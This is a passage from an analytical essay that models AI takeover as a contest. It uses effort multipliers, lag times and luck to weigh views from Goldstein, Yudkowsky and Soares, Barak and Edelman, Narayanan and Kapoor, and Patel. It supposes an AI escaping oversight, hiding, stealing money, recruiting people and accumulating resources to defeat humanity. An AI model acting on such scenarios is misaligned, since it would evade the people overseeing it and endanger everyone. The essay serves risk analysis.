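Lag time is how much later the second AGI appears. The outcome involves no luck, so any probability comes from an observer's uncertainty about the attack, lag and defence times. If these times are normally distributed, the calculation is the same as in the Lazear–Rosen tournament. In one of the paper's examples, the average times are 30 for attack, 15 for lag and 3 for defence, and the first AGI succeeds 0.3% of the time.

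This result depends heavily on how fast both sides think. Suppose both AGIs plan twice as fast, so that their attack and defence times and the spreads of those times halve, while the lag stays the same. The first AGI's chance of success rises to about 67%. If both plan ten times as fast, it is almost certain to succeed, because the attack is over long before its rival exists. In the ratio form, giving both sides the same multiplier has no effect. The lag is more like a head start, but its value grows as both sides become more intelligent. If faster AI research also shortened the lag by the same factor, the first AGI's chance of success would not change.

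Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several surviving AGIs would be safer for people than one, because a few of them might share human values. Their formula determines which AGIs survive and does not include people as contestants. Applying it to a war between AI and humanity would require separate estimates of how long people take to notice an attack and respond.

### Bargaining between AI and humans

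Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a model from political science in which two sides fight only if they fail to agree on a deal. War destroys resources, so if both sides agree on who would probably win, some division of resources always leaves both better off than fighting.

Disagreement about the effects of intelligence could therefore cause a war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. If both sides think the AI would win 9.1% of the time, both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0 and 19 to fighting. If the AI instead believes it has a multiplier of 10, which would give it an even chance, it expects 40 from fighting. The humans, who still believe 9.1%, will offer no more than 19. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a war of this kind would have no precedent.

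A growing multiplier can lead to a fight even when the sides agree on their chances of winning. If the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 9.1% to 50%, the humans can expect 81 from fighting now but at most 60 from a later deal. They therefore have a reason to attack early unless the AI can make a binding promise not to use its new strength. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth.

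Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. A dramatically stronger AI would have no more need to bargain than a person who steps on an anthill. The bargaining model takes each side's chance of winning as given, so it cannot show whether superhuman intelligence would make an AI that much stronger.

### Why a superior mind might win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose to a superintelligent AI. They describe intelligence as skill in predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. A person playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to have an even greater advantage outside chess, because people do not fully understand the rules of biology, psychology or many other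 parts of the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known comparison is with Aztec warriors who see Spanish ships arriving and could not have guessed that the visitors carried sticks that kill from a distance. They also argue that an AI without a body could earn or steal money over the internet and pay or persuade people to act for it.

These arguments give no contest success function, so any translation into a contest model is an interpretation. The Aztec comparison fits the search model in which some ideas are out of an opponent's reach, and the opponent cannot make up for this by spending more or by randomising between known defences. The argument about money adds the claim that a shortage of resources would be temporary.

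On this reading, their confidence requires at least one decisive option that the AI can find and carry out with what it has, but not a large multiplier at every task. The strongest doubts are about whether the AI could find such an option and carry it out. A weapon based on unknown biology, for example, might need laboratory trials, which take time and could attract attention.

The Spanish defeated the Aztecs with the help of many local allies and a smallpox epidemic as well as superior weapons. The alliances support the point about recruiting people, but the epidemic did not depend on Spanish intelligence.

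### Diminishing returns to long plans

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They expect business and political strategy to resemble weather forecasting, where a more sophisticated model helps over a few days but hardly at all further ahead. AI could therefore greatly outperform people at engineering without a comparable advantage at running a company or a country.

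They also compare a long-term planning AI with people who use AI tools for shorter tasks, rather than with people working alone. This reduces the AI's advantage, which depends on the ratio between the two sides' multipliers. If the AI has a multiplier of 10 and its opponents' tools give them a multiplier of 5, the ratio is 2. In the ten-to-one example with m = 1, the AI's chance of winning then falls from 50% to 17%.

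The claim about long plans can be put into a formula in at least two ways. The multiplier could shrink towards 1 as the plan gets longer, or luck could decide a growing share of outcomes. These have opposite effects for an AI side with a tenth of its opponent's resources. With a multiplier of 1, it wins 9.1% of the time. If 80% of contests are also coin tosses, it wins about 42% of the time. The essay's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on a shrinking multiplier, because luck would help an AI that started out weak.

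A long struggle also need not depend on a long plan, because frequent correction can replace prediction, as in the argument about chaos. An AI that makes better decisions than its opponents each week could win a ten-year struggle without forecasting more than a week ahead. This reply is weaker when early choices are irreversible or when the AI cannot observe the effects of its actions.

### Intelligence and power

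Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and argue that people can limit that power without limiting the capability. Companies and governments can restrict what an AI may access, monitor its actions and keep ways to shut it down. They also point out that people have become powerful mainly by using technology, and that AI is another such technology.

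They think people are already close to the limit on some important tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The near tie between AI systems and professional forecasters in summer 2026 is consistent with this prediction so far. But the AI systems had improved rapidly over the previous year, so the near tie could also be a stage on the way to a clear lead.

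Narayanan and Kapoor can be read as accepting a multiplier but expecting it to be small where luck matters most. They also expect people to control how much effort, e, an AI can apply. The second claim matters more, because a multiplier of 1,000 achieves little if the AI can use only a millionth of its opponent's resources.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Patel argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, then the most powerful heads of state are the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person ever. That definition combines a with e, so it makes "intelligence leads to power" true by definition.

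Patel argues that power comes mainly from authority and trust, because they lead large numbers of people to cooperate. Physicists do not run the world, and Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete human ones in the usual commercial ways, and thinks this more likely than a single AI outwitting everybody.

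One possible model sets effective effort equal to √(technical skill × authority). Multiplying skill by 100 while authority stays fixed then multiplies effective effort by only 10. If instead every unit of skill needs a matching unit of authority, skill beyond the available authority adds nothing. An AI could escape this limit by gaining authority or finding a way to do without it.

The weak link between intelligence and power among people is poor evidence about how powerful a superhuman AI would be. Suppose the cleverest person's effort multiplier is only twice the least clever person's, while the resources people control differ by a factor of a million. Intelligence would then explain very little of who is powerful, even though doubling the multiplier would help as much as doubling one's resources. An AI's multiplier might be far outside the human range. An AI could also copy itself, and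 the copies would form a large organisation with fewer of the trust problems that limit human ones.

### Where the two sides part

Arguments about AI risk differ on whether the effort multiplier has a limit. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new options to keep appearing as intelligence grows, while Narayanan and Kapoor think some important tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Both could be right about different activities. For example, the limit may be low for forecasting an election but not for designing a weapon. An AI that can choose where to compete would avoid activities with low limits.

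Another is about how much luck nobody can remove. The effects of both disagreements depend on the AI side's resources, as the following chances show for m = 1:

| AI side's share of its opponent's resources | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 1,000 | Multiplier of 1,000, with 20% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 50% | 99% | 89% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

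Irreducible noise gives people some chance against a far superior AI, but it does not make the conflict safe. An 89% chance of losing is hardly more acceptable than 99% if the loss is permanent. The 10% in the bottom row is also hard to believe, because a side with almost no resources may be unable to exploit good luck. The amount of luck is probably the least important of these disagreements for judging whether AI is dangerous.

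Resources may matter more than either. A newly escaped AI that has to hide may start with very little. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could acquire more, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary security and oversight could prevent this. If the AI side's resources grow by 10% a year relative to its opponent's, it needs about 24 years to close a tenfold gap. If its relative resources double each year, it needs a little over three, which leaves people much less time to notice and respond.

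But an AI might never be short of resources. If companies and governments let AI systems run factories, budgets and weapons, those systems would start with whatever they had been given. An AI side with as many resources as its opponent has an even chance of winning without any multiplier. Patel's automated firms could gain those resources through ordinary commerce, with no escape or secret plan. The ten-to-one example would then describe the wrong starting point, and the most important decisions would be about what to hand over to AI.
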